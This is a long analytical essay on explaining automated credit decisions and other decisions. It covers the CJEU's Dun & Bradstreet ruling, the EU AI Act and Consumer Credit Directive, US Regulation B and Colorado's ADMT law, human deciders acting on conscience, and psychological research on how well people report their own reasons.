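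CK asked how the agency had assessed her. It sent her a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But this information showed that she had very good credit, the opposite of the assessment that had lost her the contract. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied even though it had sent CK nothing more, so she went to court again.

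The Viennese court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to hand over a great deal:

- the personal data it had used about CK
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, produced by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account.

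The Court of Justice, which the Viennese court had asked for guidance, instead reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. CK therefore had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, and the agency could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, but left that for the Viennese court to decide. This would be a counterfactual explanation, like telling the loan applicant that she could have borrowed $60,000.

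The judgment rejects formulas because an explanation must be intelligible. The word "actually" adds an equally important requirement, that the explanation be faithful. "Equal weighting" is short and simple, but it seems to describe a calculation in which CK was a good risk. If the Viennese court finds that a different assessment led to the refusal, the agency has to explain that assessment.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company cannot decide for itself to withhold information on that ground. It must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. An Austrian statute that generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR, because it fixed the result of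 that weighing in advance. An authority or court may therefore be able to check the formula even if CK never sees it.

A counterfactual can still omit an important factor in the decision. Suppose a lender's model rates women as worse risks than otherwise identical men. The lender could truthfully tell a woman that it would have approved a smaller loan, without revealing that her sex had raised her predicted risk. The judgment gives her some protection because she must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used. She would learn that the data included her sex, but not necessarily that it had counted against her.

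### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone, or that depend heavily on its score. If a loan officer uses a model's score as one consideration among several, the applicant may not have this right. Two newer EU laws cover some decisions that the GDPR right does not.

Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask for a review. Member states have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026. But it excludes mortgages, loans to buy property and loans above €100,000. The older Mortgage Credit Directive requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant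 that the decision was automated, but not how the system reached it. The woman would therefore have to rely on the GDPR to get an explanation of the decision on her property loan.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that rate people's creditworthiness. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore displaces Article 86 for credit scoring. That is persuasive for ordinary consumer loans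 but less so for home loans, which the directive excludes. If a loan officer with real discretion refused a mortgage, Article 86 might give the applicant her only right to an explanation.

It is less clear whether she could use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For credit scoring, the new date is 2 December 2027. Those duties and the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in Chapter III of the Act, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, Article 86 therefore already applies in December 2026, but a lender could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Omnibus did not change the dates for the GDPR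 or the Consumer Credit Directive.

### American credit notices

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender is not being specific enough if it cites only its internal standards or policies, or reports only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

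Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender cannot leave out a principal reason. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender does not have to tell her how or why a factor counted against her. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence".

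The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to find the principal reasons in a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 100 and the woman scores 92:

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
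|---|---|---|---|
| Income relative to loan | 12 | 30 | 26 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 22 | 36 |
| Credit history | 60 | 50 | 58 |
| **Total** | **92** | **102** | **120** |

She falls furthest behind on income (18 points) when compared with people who barely passed, and on time in her job (16 points) when compared with all applicants. A lender that gave only the top reason could lawfully choose either. It could not cite her credit history under either method, because hers is better than average, even if credit history is the most important factor in the model overall. A notice that followed the ranking in the original loan scenario, which puts credit history first, would therefore be misleading.

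In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency that oversees lenders, took the position that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau warned lenders against just choosing the closest reason on its sample form. For example, if a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

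The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. This removed a clear official statement that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining a refusal. Applicants kept their right to an explanation because the Act and Regulation B still required specific reasons. Neither contains an exception for opaque models, so a lender that cannot work out why its model refused an applicant still cannot send her a lawful notice.

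### Colorado's additions

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which the governor signed in May 2026, adds to the federal notice. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about credit, jobs, housing and other important matters. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a business must describe the system's role in plain language within 30 days of an adverse decision. The person can also have false data corrected and ask for meaningful human review.

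The state's first draft of the detailed rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), gave examples of what a notice should contain. Like Regulation B, it treated "internal standards or policies" as too vague, but it accepted "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough. If a risk score was a principal reason, the business would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. A business that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. The federal bureau had argued much the same before it withdrew its guidance. The draft was weaker than EU law on trade secrets, because it let a business withhold them as long as it told the applicant.

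The adopted rules may not include all of these examples. The National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that an October draft changed the required contents of notices, and the department adopted its rules on 19 November. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules let lenders use their federal notices if the notices also meet the state's requirements.

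The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it then because the AI company xAI has challenged it in federal court. According to *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Moore & Van Allen, xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted, or until about 17 December, to ask the court to block the Act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

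### Two notices for the refused loan

Suppose the finance company is American and its model refused the woman mainly because the loan was too large for her income. This notice would fail:

> We refused your application because you did not reach the qualifying score in our automated lending system.

This one would pass:

> We refused your application because your income is too low for the amount of credit you requested.

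Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B covers both cases. The first notice gives one of the two answers that the regulation expressly rejects. The second complies only because the reason it gives was in fact the principal reason for the refusal. If the refusal had been based on her postcode, the same sentence would be unlawful, even though it would be just as specific. The full letter must also include some standard information, such as the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. In Colorado, it would also have to explain her rights to correction and review, and how to find out more about the system.

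If she had applied in Vienna and the model had decided alone, Article 15 of the GDPR would apply, and the second notice would probably not be detailed enough, because it leaves out which of her data the lender used and how. The lender would come closer to meeting the Court's standard if it wrote: "Our system compared your income, credit history and employment with the loan you asked for. With the same details, it would have approved $60,000."

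### Explanation or justification

None of these notices has to show that the refusal was right. A lender can meet Regulation B's specificity requirement by truthfully telling an applicant that it does not lend to people from her part of town, although that policy may well be illegal. Similarly, the Colorado Department of Law accepted "health condition information" as a sufficiently specific reason in its August draft, but warned that its sample notices did not imply that a business could lawfully use the information in them.

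Other rules determine whether a reason is acceptable. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by sex or race, among other things, and the Consumer Credit Directive limits creditworthiness assessments to relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. The notice helps an applicant invoke these rules by giving her facts that only the lender had.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues that the European right to an explanation should also include a legal justification, because technical accounts of a model rarely tell applicants anything they can act on. The guidelines endorsed by the European Data Protection Board give this reading some support, since under them a company should explain why the data it uses are relevant. But the Court of Justice required only an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually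 applied. The counterfactual it suggested would give CK something to act on without justifying the decision.

Public bodies come closest to having to both explain and justify their decisions. A housing officer who refuses an application has to give the reasons he acted on, and a court can quash the refusal if those reasons are bad in law. A bank's refusal letter also has to give the bank's real reasons, but it can meet the notice rules even if those reasons are poor.

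## Leaders, representatives and jurors who decided by conscience

People have long accepted some serious decisions without hearing the reasons. Until 2012 a French jury could send a man to prison for life and tell him only that it had answered "yes" to the questions about his guilt. Members of the German parliament still have no legal duty to explain their votes. Anyone who thinks people should reject unexplained AI decisions has to say what made these human decisions acceptable and whether a machine could meet the same conditions.

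### What it means to decide by conscience

Suppose four members of a parliament vote against a bill to allow assisted dying. One votes on a whim. One follows her party's instructions. One is a doctor who has treated thousands of dying patients and predicts from experience that the bill's safeguards will fail. The last has listened to the arguments and concluded that the state must not help people to die, and she would vote that way even if it meant losing her seat.

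Only the last member decides by conscience, a person's own sense of right and wrong, which they treat as binding on their conduct. The man who votes on a whim could vote the other way tomorrow without feeling he had done wrong. The woman who obeys her party follows a rule that any colleague could apply with the same result.

Expertise is easier to confuse with conscience, because experts often can't say how they know something. John Stuart Mill's *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843) describes a Scottish manufacturer who hired an English dyer, famous for his fine colours, to teach the other workmen. The dyer measured his ingredients by the handful, and when the manufacturer asked him to convert the handfuls into weights, he couldn't. Still, anyone could see from the cloth that the colour was good. No similar test can show whether the fourth member voted rightly, so the people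 affected by her vote depend more on her character.

A leader who decides by conscience can still give reasons. In September 1974 the American president Gerald Ford pardoned his predecessor, Richard Nixon, for any federal crimes he had committed in office. The constitution did not require Ford to give reasons, but he gave several in a televised speech. He argued that a fair trial might be a long way off and that the proceedings would divide the country. He also said that his conscience made the pardon his duty. Ford's arguments were normative reasons, and a viewer could assess them without knowing anything about him. Many people suspected that he had promised Nixon the pardon in return for the presidency. That suspicion concerned his motivating reason, so arguments about fair trials could not remove it. The following month Ford denied making such a deal before a committee of Congress.

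### Burke and the free mandate

Edmund Burke gave the best-known defence of a representative's conscience in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774), just after the city elected him to the House of Commons. The winner of Bristol's other seat had said voters should be able to give their members binding instructions. Burke agreed that a member should work hard for his constituents and always put their interests before his own. But he said a member should not sacrifice to his constituents "his unbiassed opinion, his mature judgment, his enlightened conscience".

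Burke granted that the voters' will should prevail if government were only a matter of will, but he argued that making laws requires reason and judgement. Members hear the arguments in Parliament, while their voters may be 300 miles away, and instructions from those voters would settle the conclusion before the discussion began. A member also serves the whole nation, so he has to oppose his own city when its interest plainly conflicts with the general good. The editorial introduction to Econlib's *Miscellaneous Writings* describes the judgement Burke had in mind as prudent, practical reason.

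Burke refused to take orders from his constituents, but he did not claim a right to keep his reasons from them. In the same speech he promised the voters "a respectful frankness of communication", and he kept the promise. When he later supported freer trade with Ireland, which many Bristol merchants opposed, he wrote to them to explain why. In 1780 he returned to defend his record in *A Speech of Edmund Burke, Esq. at the Guildhall, in Bristol*. He is a poor precedent for an opaque AI system because his constituents could hear his reasons and argue with them.

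Under Article 38 of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law* (1949), members of the Bundestag, the German parliament, represent the whole people and are "responsible only to their conscience". In practice they usually vote with their party, which can refuse to nominate a dissenting member at the next election but cannot take away her seat. The parties sometimes let members vote freely. Before the vote on same-sex marriage in June 2017, Chancellor Angela Merkel called it a question of conscience. She then voted against, and told reporters that she understood marriage in the Basic Law to mean a man and a woman. The Bundestag's rules allowed her to explain her vote but did not require her to.

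### Mansfield's governor and the French juror

Lord Mansfield, in contrast, recommended giving no reasons at all. He was chief justice of the King's Bench for 32 years and, according to the London Review of Books' *I have no books to consult*, modernised the common law. In Mill's version of the story, a man with good practical sense but no legal training was about to govern a colony and preside over its courts. Mansfield advised him to decide boldly, because he would probably be right, but never to give reasons, because they would almost certainly be wrong. The quotation website WIST (2021) has a blunter version from an 1867 book. Mansfield died in 1793, so both writers were repeating an old anecdote.

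Mill thought that the governor would be guided by impressions from past experience and that any reason he gave would be an afterthought. Mansfield's advice is therefore mainly about expertise. Mill also thought Mansfield would have much preferred an equally experienced judge who could explain and justify his judgements. The governor was the best person available, and withholding his reasons kept him from adding bad law to a good decision and gave the losing party less to use in an appeal.

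Mansfield did not follow the advice himself. He gave reasons for his judgements in open court, which exposed him to criticism. In a 1770 letter in *The Letters of Junius*, an anonymous political writer accused him of abandoning precedent and fixed rules for his own ideas of justice.

French jurors decide by conscience. Before the Revolution, French judges followed rules that set how much each kind of proof was worth, and two good eyewitnesses or a confession could amount to full proof. The reformers of 1791 replaced those rules with the jurors' inner conviction. Article 353 of today's Code of Criminal Procedure still contains much of the instruction that jurors heard for two centuries. Jurors do not have to account for how they became convinced. They must search their consciences, in silence, for the impression that the evidence has made on their reason, and then answer a single question,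 "Avez-vous une intime conviction?" ("Are you inwardly convinced?").

A juror is a closer comparison for an opaque model than Burke is, because the defendant never hears an individual juror's reasons. But jurors still have to listen to the evidence and reason about it. Other safeguards are part of why the law can excuse them from reporting their reasoning.

### Known character

One such safeguard is knowing the decider. Bristol's merchants nominated Burke only after voting had begun, according to the editor's note to the *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, but he had already sat in the House of Commons for nine years. Voters could find out what he had defended and whether he had stood by it when it was unpopular. Knowing a person's character gives us some idea of how they would decide new questions, which a success rate alone usually doesn't.

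Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a document in January 2026 that might serve a similar purpose. Claude's constitution describes the values and character the company wants the model to have, including honesty and care for the people it deals with, and generally favours good judgement over strict rules. Anthropic also uses it to train the model.

A user can consult the constitution to predict how Claude will handle a new request. If Claude gives a bad answer, a critic can use the document to work out whether Anthropic failed to achieve what it intended or intended the wrong thing. But the constitution is closer to a job description than to an employer's reference, because it describes what Anthropic wants from Claude rather than what Claude has done. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that its training methods are imperfect and that Claude may not turn out as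 described.

Tests can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose outside examiners write 1,000 difficult cases in which the constitution clearly favours one answer, and the model gives that answer in 970. That result would be much better evidence of the model's character than the constitution alone, although the examiners would need the constitution to decide what to test. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the company released a new version, whereas Burke was the same man when voters judged him in 1780 as when they elected him in 1774. Neither a constitution nor these tests would help with the finance company's loan model, because it calculates a risk of default and has no character.

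### The humble leader and the algorithm

*Algorithms, leadership, and morality* (McGuire and De Cremer, 2023) tested whether information about a leader's character makes people more willing to accept a moral decision. Participants recruited online worked as "Employee 2" in a simulated company. Their leader was an algorithm, a human, or a human presented as humble. The leader then made a decision in a business dilemma. Participants led by the algorithm also saw a picture of the code that had supposedly chosen Bauer Industries as a sponsor.

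Participants rated the algorithm's decision as less fair, trustworthy and legitimate than either human leader's. They were also less willing to accept it and thought worse of the organisation, and the statistical analysis linked both results to the lower ratings. Results for the ordinary human leader and the humble one did not differ significantly on any measure. McGuire and De Cremer conclude that people prefer human leaders mainly because they are human, whatever their moral values.

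The first result is more convincing than the second. McGuire and De Cremer calculated that they needed about 176 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect across the three groups, but they had slightly fewer. If the groups were about equal, each had fewer than 60 people, so a comparison of the two human leaders would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. It would often miss a smaller one, so humility might have made some difference. Learning that a stranger is humble is also very different from following a politician for nine years. And only one group saw the code, which may itself have put some people off.

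Other experiments show that the preference for humans depends on the task. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, people chose between human and algorithmic deciders that performed equally well on average. The 1,567 people who considered decisions about crime were 7.6 percentage points more likely to choose a human, while the gap was 4.3 points among the 1,416 who considered loans. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants knew that human and algorithmic recommendations were equally accurate on average and chose the algorithm's 66% of the time.

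Moral controversy seems to matter more than whether people like algorithms in general. One forecasting study in *Robo-investment aversion* found no overall dislike of algorithms, but people used human advice differently when the investments were morally controversial. The experiments in *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?* complicate that. Participants read about an employee who refused to help a selfish colleague, then saw how a human or an AI manager judged the refusal. Whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference. When participants saw two opposing judgements side by side, they preferred the AI's only when it approved of the refusal and a human condemned it.

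These studies suggest that a company can't assume people will give a machine the same freedom they give a person. None of them shows that people are right to prefer human deciders.

### A shared human situation

People also have reasons for the preference that don't depend on prejudice. A member of the Bundestag has to live under the laws she votes for. A juror could become the victim of a crime, or be tried for one he didn't commit. Both have something to lose if such decisions go badly, and they know roughly what a prison sentence or a bereavement is like. The accused can also guess how a juror thinks, because both are human.

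An AI system does not share this situation. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may often reason in ways that people recognise, but a model that wrongly refuses someone a mortgage will never need one itself. A *Book review* on the forum LessWrong quotes a passage from *Genesis* in which Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie doubt that AIs can have dignity, because they "are not born, do not die, feel neither insecurity nor fear".

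Human deciders often share only part of the situation of the people their decisions affect. Only about 5,000 men could vote in Bristol when Burke spoke, so he also made laws for thousands of people there who had no say in his election. A well-paid loan officer who owns her home may have little idea what a refusal means to a tenant facing eviction. People have some reason to expect care from a decider who shares their situation, but institutions have rarely relied on that alone.

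### Blame, removal and limits of office

Burke withdrew from the 1780 election in Bristol when he saw that he was going to lose. Ford's approval rating fell by about 20 points after he pardoned Nixon, and he lost the presidency two years later. Voters could punish both men without knowing their real motives, because they could see what the men had done.

A lender can remove a model more quickly than voters can remove a politician, and from every branch at once. But the threat of removal does not make the model more careful, because the model has nothing to lose. The threat can only influence the managers who chose the model, and only if other people can see how it decides. Everyone in Bristol could find out what Burke had done about Irish trade, but each refused applicant sees only their own letter. To expose its managers to blame in the same way, the lender would have to publish its decisions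 in bulk, including how many people it refused in each district and how many of those refusals a reviewer later reversed.

Jurors face hardly any blame, and their task is over before anybody could remove them. Their power is acceptable partly because it is small. They answer set questions about one case, and a higher court can often order a new trial. In *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 1*, Adams copied out Mansfield's remark that civil jury trials could not continue "without a Power somewhere, to grant new Tryals". Ford's power to pardon was limited too, since it covered only federal offences.

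Limits like these are the easiest of the human safeguards to apply to AI, because they require nothing of the machine. The finance company could let its model approve loans but send every proposed refusal to a loan officer. If the model proposed refusing 4,000 of 10,000 applicants and each review took 15 minutes, the company would have to pay for 1,000 hours of work. The officer would also have to review each file properly, since a person who accepts whatever the model proposes does not limit it.

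### Several deciders

At a first trial in a French assize court, six jurors and three professional judges vote by secret ballot, and they need at least seven votes to convict. Suppose each of the nine has a 20% chance of wrongly believing that an innocent person is guilty, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least seven of them are wrong together is

36 × 0.2<sup>7</sup> × 0.8<sup>2</sup> + 9 × 0.2<sup>8</sup> × 0.8 + 0.2<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.0003,

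or about 1 in 3,200. Real jurors hear the same witnesses and influence one another, so the true protection is weaker. But an odd conviction held by one juror rarely decides a case.

Nine copies of a model that give the same output for the same file offer no such protection. If one is wrong about an applicant, all nine are, and the chance of a mistake stays at 20%. Nine models from different companies would be better, though they might share mistakes if the companies had trained them on similar records. Today, an applicant can try another lender if one loan officer treats her unfairly, but if every lender uses the same model, they will all give her the same answer.

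### Weber on conviction and responsibility

The German sociologist Max Weber challenged the freedom to decide by conscience in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), where he contrasted two attitudes. A politician with an ethic of conviction does what he believes is right and, if it ends badly, blames the world or other people's stupidity. A politician with an ethic of responsibility accepts that he must answer for the foreseeable results of his actions.

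Weber wanted politicians to keep their convictions. He admired the mature person who feels responsible for the consequences of his actions and still, at some point, says like Martin Luther that he can do no other. On this view, a leader may act on his conscience but must still answer for the outcome. Ford's speech roughly met that standard, because he discussed what a trial would do to the country as well as what his conscience told him.

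Weber also thought that a political leader's honour lies in taking personal responsibility that he cannot pass on. If a lender answered complaints by saying that its model followed good principles, it would be making the excuse Weber criticised. Somebody at the company has to answer for the loans it wrongly refused.

### Jurors lose part of their freedom

In 2004 a jury in Liège convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering the Belgian politician André Cools, and the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison. He was tried with seven other people. Only four of the 32 questions put to the jury were about him, and the jury answered "yes" to all four. Taxquet complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he could not tell why the jury had convicted him.

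The Court's Grand Chamber agreed with him in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), but it did not require jurors to give reasons. It held that the accused and the public must be able to understand a verdict, and that a country can make this possible in other ways. A judge can direct the jury on the law and the evidence, the questions put to the jury can be precise enough to show what it decided, and a higher court can hear an appeal. The questions in Taxquet's case were brief and the same for all the defendants. They did not show which evidence had counted against him, and he could not appeal on the facts.

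In France, a court acquitted Maurice Agnelet in 2006 of murdering Agnès Le Roux, a casino heiress who had disappeared in 1977. A second court convicted him on appeal the next year. Neither court gave reasons, so he never learned why they had disagreed. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2013 that the second trial had been unfair.

By then the French parliament had changed the law. Since January 2012, a judge on the assize court has had to write down the main evidence that convinced the court of the accused's guilt. The reasons must come from what the judges and jurors discussed before they voted. Article 353 still excuses individual jurors from explaining how they became convinced, but it now makes this subject to the court's duty to give reasons.

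The reform shows that a group can keep inner conviction as its standard of proof and still give the accused written reasons to challenge. But because the ballot is secret, the judge who writes those reasons can't know what moved each juror, and he may not have voted with the majority himself. His statement shows that the group discussed evidence that could support a guilty verdict, and a higher court can check whether it does. This makes the statement good evidence that the verdict could be justified, but weaker evidence of why anyone voted for it.

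### Doctors who refuse on grounds of conscience

Medicine still allows considerable scope for individual conscience. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, doctors and nurses with a conscientious objection need not take part in an abortion unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. If a case comes to court, the objector has to prove that the objection is conscientious. In Scotland, a statement under oath is enough. The objection therefore has to be sincere, but the objector does not have to show that the reasons behind it are good.

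Some ethicists think it should ask for more. The philosopher Robert Card argues that doctors who refuse should have to state their reasons and let others judge whether they are reasonable, much as military boards assess people who object to fighting. A pharmacist might refuse to sell a drug because he is mistaken about how it works, and nobody could correct him without hearing his reason. Julian Savulescu, one of the philosophers who proposed justification as a substitute for explanation, went further in the *British Medical Journal* in 2006, arguing that doctors' consciences should have little influence on the care patients receive.

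Jason Marsh (2014) replied to the demand for reasons with a dilemma. If a panel accepts any argument that others can understand, nearly every opponent of abortion will pass, because philosophers have published plenty of such arguments. If it accepts only arguments that settle the question, nearly everyone will fail, including many doctors who think abortion is permissible. The dilemma is a serious problem for a panel that has to judge the morality of abortion, but less serious for one that only looks for factual mistakes and prejudice, such as a doctor's refusal to treat patients of a particular race.

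Anthropic's constitution for Claude takes a position close to the British one. Claude may decline a task on ethical grounds and need not always give its reasons, but it should say that it is declining and must not secretly do the work badly. That is reasonable when the user can easily get help elsewhere, as a patient can if the hospital has another doctor.

But refusing to take part differs from deciding what happens to somebody else. A doctor who will not perform an abortion claims control over her own conduct, not a right to decide, without giving reasons, that the patient may not have one. If a lender used a language model to assess loan applications, the model's freedom to decline a task without explanation would not entitle the lender to refuse a loan without explanation.

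### When experts have to satisfy outsiders

The best argument for leaving some judgement unexplained is in C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022). Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can follow. If they have to justify themselves to outsiders, they can invent reasons that outsiders will accept, and Onora O'Neill had already warned that demands for transparency encourage that kind of deception. Nguyen also worries that honest experts may start to act only on reasons that outsiders can follow, which would make their decisions worse even though their explanations were true.

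A hypothetical nurse decides which patients in an emergency department should see a doctor at once. In a typical month she sends 30 patients because they meet written criteria and another 10 because they look ill in a way that she recognises but can't describe. Four of those 10 turn out to be seriously ill. The hospital then tells her to record a reason for every patient that a manager without medical training could check. She could make up a symptom for each of the 10, which would make the records unreliable, or obey honestly and stop sending them, which would keep the records accurate but leave four seriously ill people waiting.

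Nguyen still thinks experts should be accountable. Demands for transparency also expose corruption and bias, and the nurse's sense of who looks ill might work badly for patients with darker skin. He thinks institutions have to weigh the damage transparency does to expert judgment against the harm of leaving corruption and bias hidden. They can sometimes reduce both by having experts explain their decisions to a different audience. A senior nurse could review the 10 cases and understand much that the manager would miss, and the hospital could compare the nurse's hunches with the eventual diagnoses for different groups of patients.

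The argument applies to AI to the extent that a model has learned useful patterns that people can't put into words, since a lender that switched to a readable scorecard would lose those patterns. But the nurse deserves some freedom because her hospital soon learns which of her patients were seriously ill, and because other nurses can question her. The finance company doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, and there are no people who recognise the same patterns as its model and could point out the model's mistakes.

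## Whether people know the reasons for their own decisions

Unlike the nurse who knows she can't describe what she sees in a seriously ill patient, other people readily give a reason for what they did and get it wrong. If that happens often, an applicant who hears a loan officer's reasons for refusing a loan may understand the decision little better than one who gets an unexplained score from a model. Some philosophers conclude that it is unfair to ask more of machines than we get from people.

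### The equal opacity argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make the best-known case for this conclusion. They support a legal right to an explanation but think that some people expect too much of it. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee wanted to keep AI systems out of decisions with a substantial impact on someone's life unless they could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". The committee accepted that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues reply that human deciders can't meet such a standard either. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

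1. People often cannot report what caused their decisions.
2. We accept the reasons they give anyway, because those reasons are good enough for practical purposes.
3. AI systems can supply reasons of the same kind.
4. How much explanation a decision needs depends on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes it.
5. So it is a double standard to ask more of machines.

To support the first premise, Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". Few loan officers would record appearance as a reason for their decision. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a review which found that hostile publicity about a case affects judges much as it affects jurors, however hard both try to be impartial.

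The second premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a friend asks why Mary stayed at home on Saturday and is told that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This answer explains her behaviour by what she believes and wants, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance. It is far more useful to the friend than a description of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of AI decisions should be given at the same level. An insurer's system could show a driver how much each factor counted, or that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night.

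Some writers allow a stricter standard for machines in some cases, for instance if AI became much more accurate and less biased than people. Researchers quoted in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, argue instead that it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people "that we delude ourselves to understand". The magazine rightly points out that this argument depends on evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

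### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Much of the evidence for the first premise goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). They asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because they looked from left to right and put off choosing. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered, and many looked worried by the question. In a survey using four different nightgowns, 378 people also tended to prefer those on the right.

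In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could still remember the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide". When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them, but they were bad at judging which answers had been influenced. For some answers nobody reported an influence, while for others the number of people who reported one was more than twice the number probably affected.

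People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who read it thought it had made the passage more moving. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect.

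Nisbett and Wilson explain that last result by proposing that people work out what would plausibly cause their judgement, as an onlooker might, rather than observing what did cause it. On this theory people will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one. Somebody who says she jumped because of a loud bang is probably correct, even if she is only inferring it.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose tasks on which they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson were also no better than the participants at predicting which factors would matter. In one test, most people who watched an out-of-focus film correctly said that the focus had not affected their ratings. The stockings were an especially hard case because shoppers had no difference in quality to cite.

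*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study by confusing a mental process with its causes. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and judged the last one softest, without knowing that its position made it seem softer. The distinction is sound, but a rejected job applicant would want to know the causes too. An employer may know that she rejected him because his experience looked thin, without knowing that it looked thin to her because of his foreign surname.

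### Choice blindness

In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues thought that research on Nisbett and Wilson's claim had stalled partly because nobody knew what a genuine report of one's reasons should look like. They wanted to compare ordinary reports with ones they knew to be wrong.

Experimenters have used a card trick to get people to explain choices they did not make. A participant looks at photographs of two women's faces and picks the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter then shows him the photograph he supposedly picked and asks why he chose it, but has sometimes secretly swapped it for the other one. In a first study, published in 2005, participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In a later study, 80 people had four seconds to choose between the faces in each of 15 pairs. Each person explained six choices,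 three of which the experimenters had reversed. Participants noticed 66 of the 240 reversals (27.5%).

In those cases people usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One said, "Well it is the eyes, I like big eyes." Johansson and colleagues compared 163 such reports with 228 reports about real choices. They counted the kinds of words people used and used a statistical method to measure how similar the reports were in meaning, and found very few differences. In the 2005 study, independent raters had found the false reports just as emotional, detailed and certain as those about real choices.

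A listener therefore can't tell whether an explanation is true from how fluent and confident it is. But the similarity does not prove that people also invented their reasons for the choices they really made, because someone who picked a face for its eyes and someone who is guessing at their reason would both mention the eyes.

### Considered and recorded decisions

These experiments studied quick, minor choices, and nobody took notes. But a loan officer may spend an hour on an application. If the company has a written limit of 20 times the applicant's monthly income, she can note in the file that the applicant asked for about 23 times. A colleague can repeat the division from the figures on file and compare the result with the limit, so the officer's memory of her own thoughts hardly matters.

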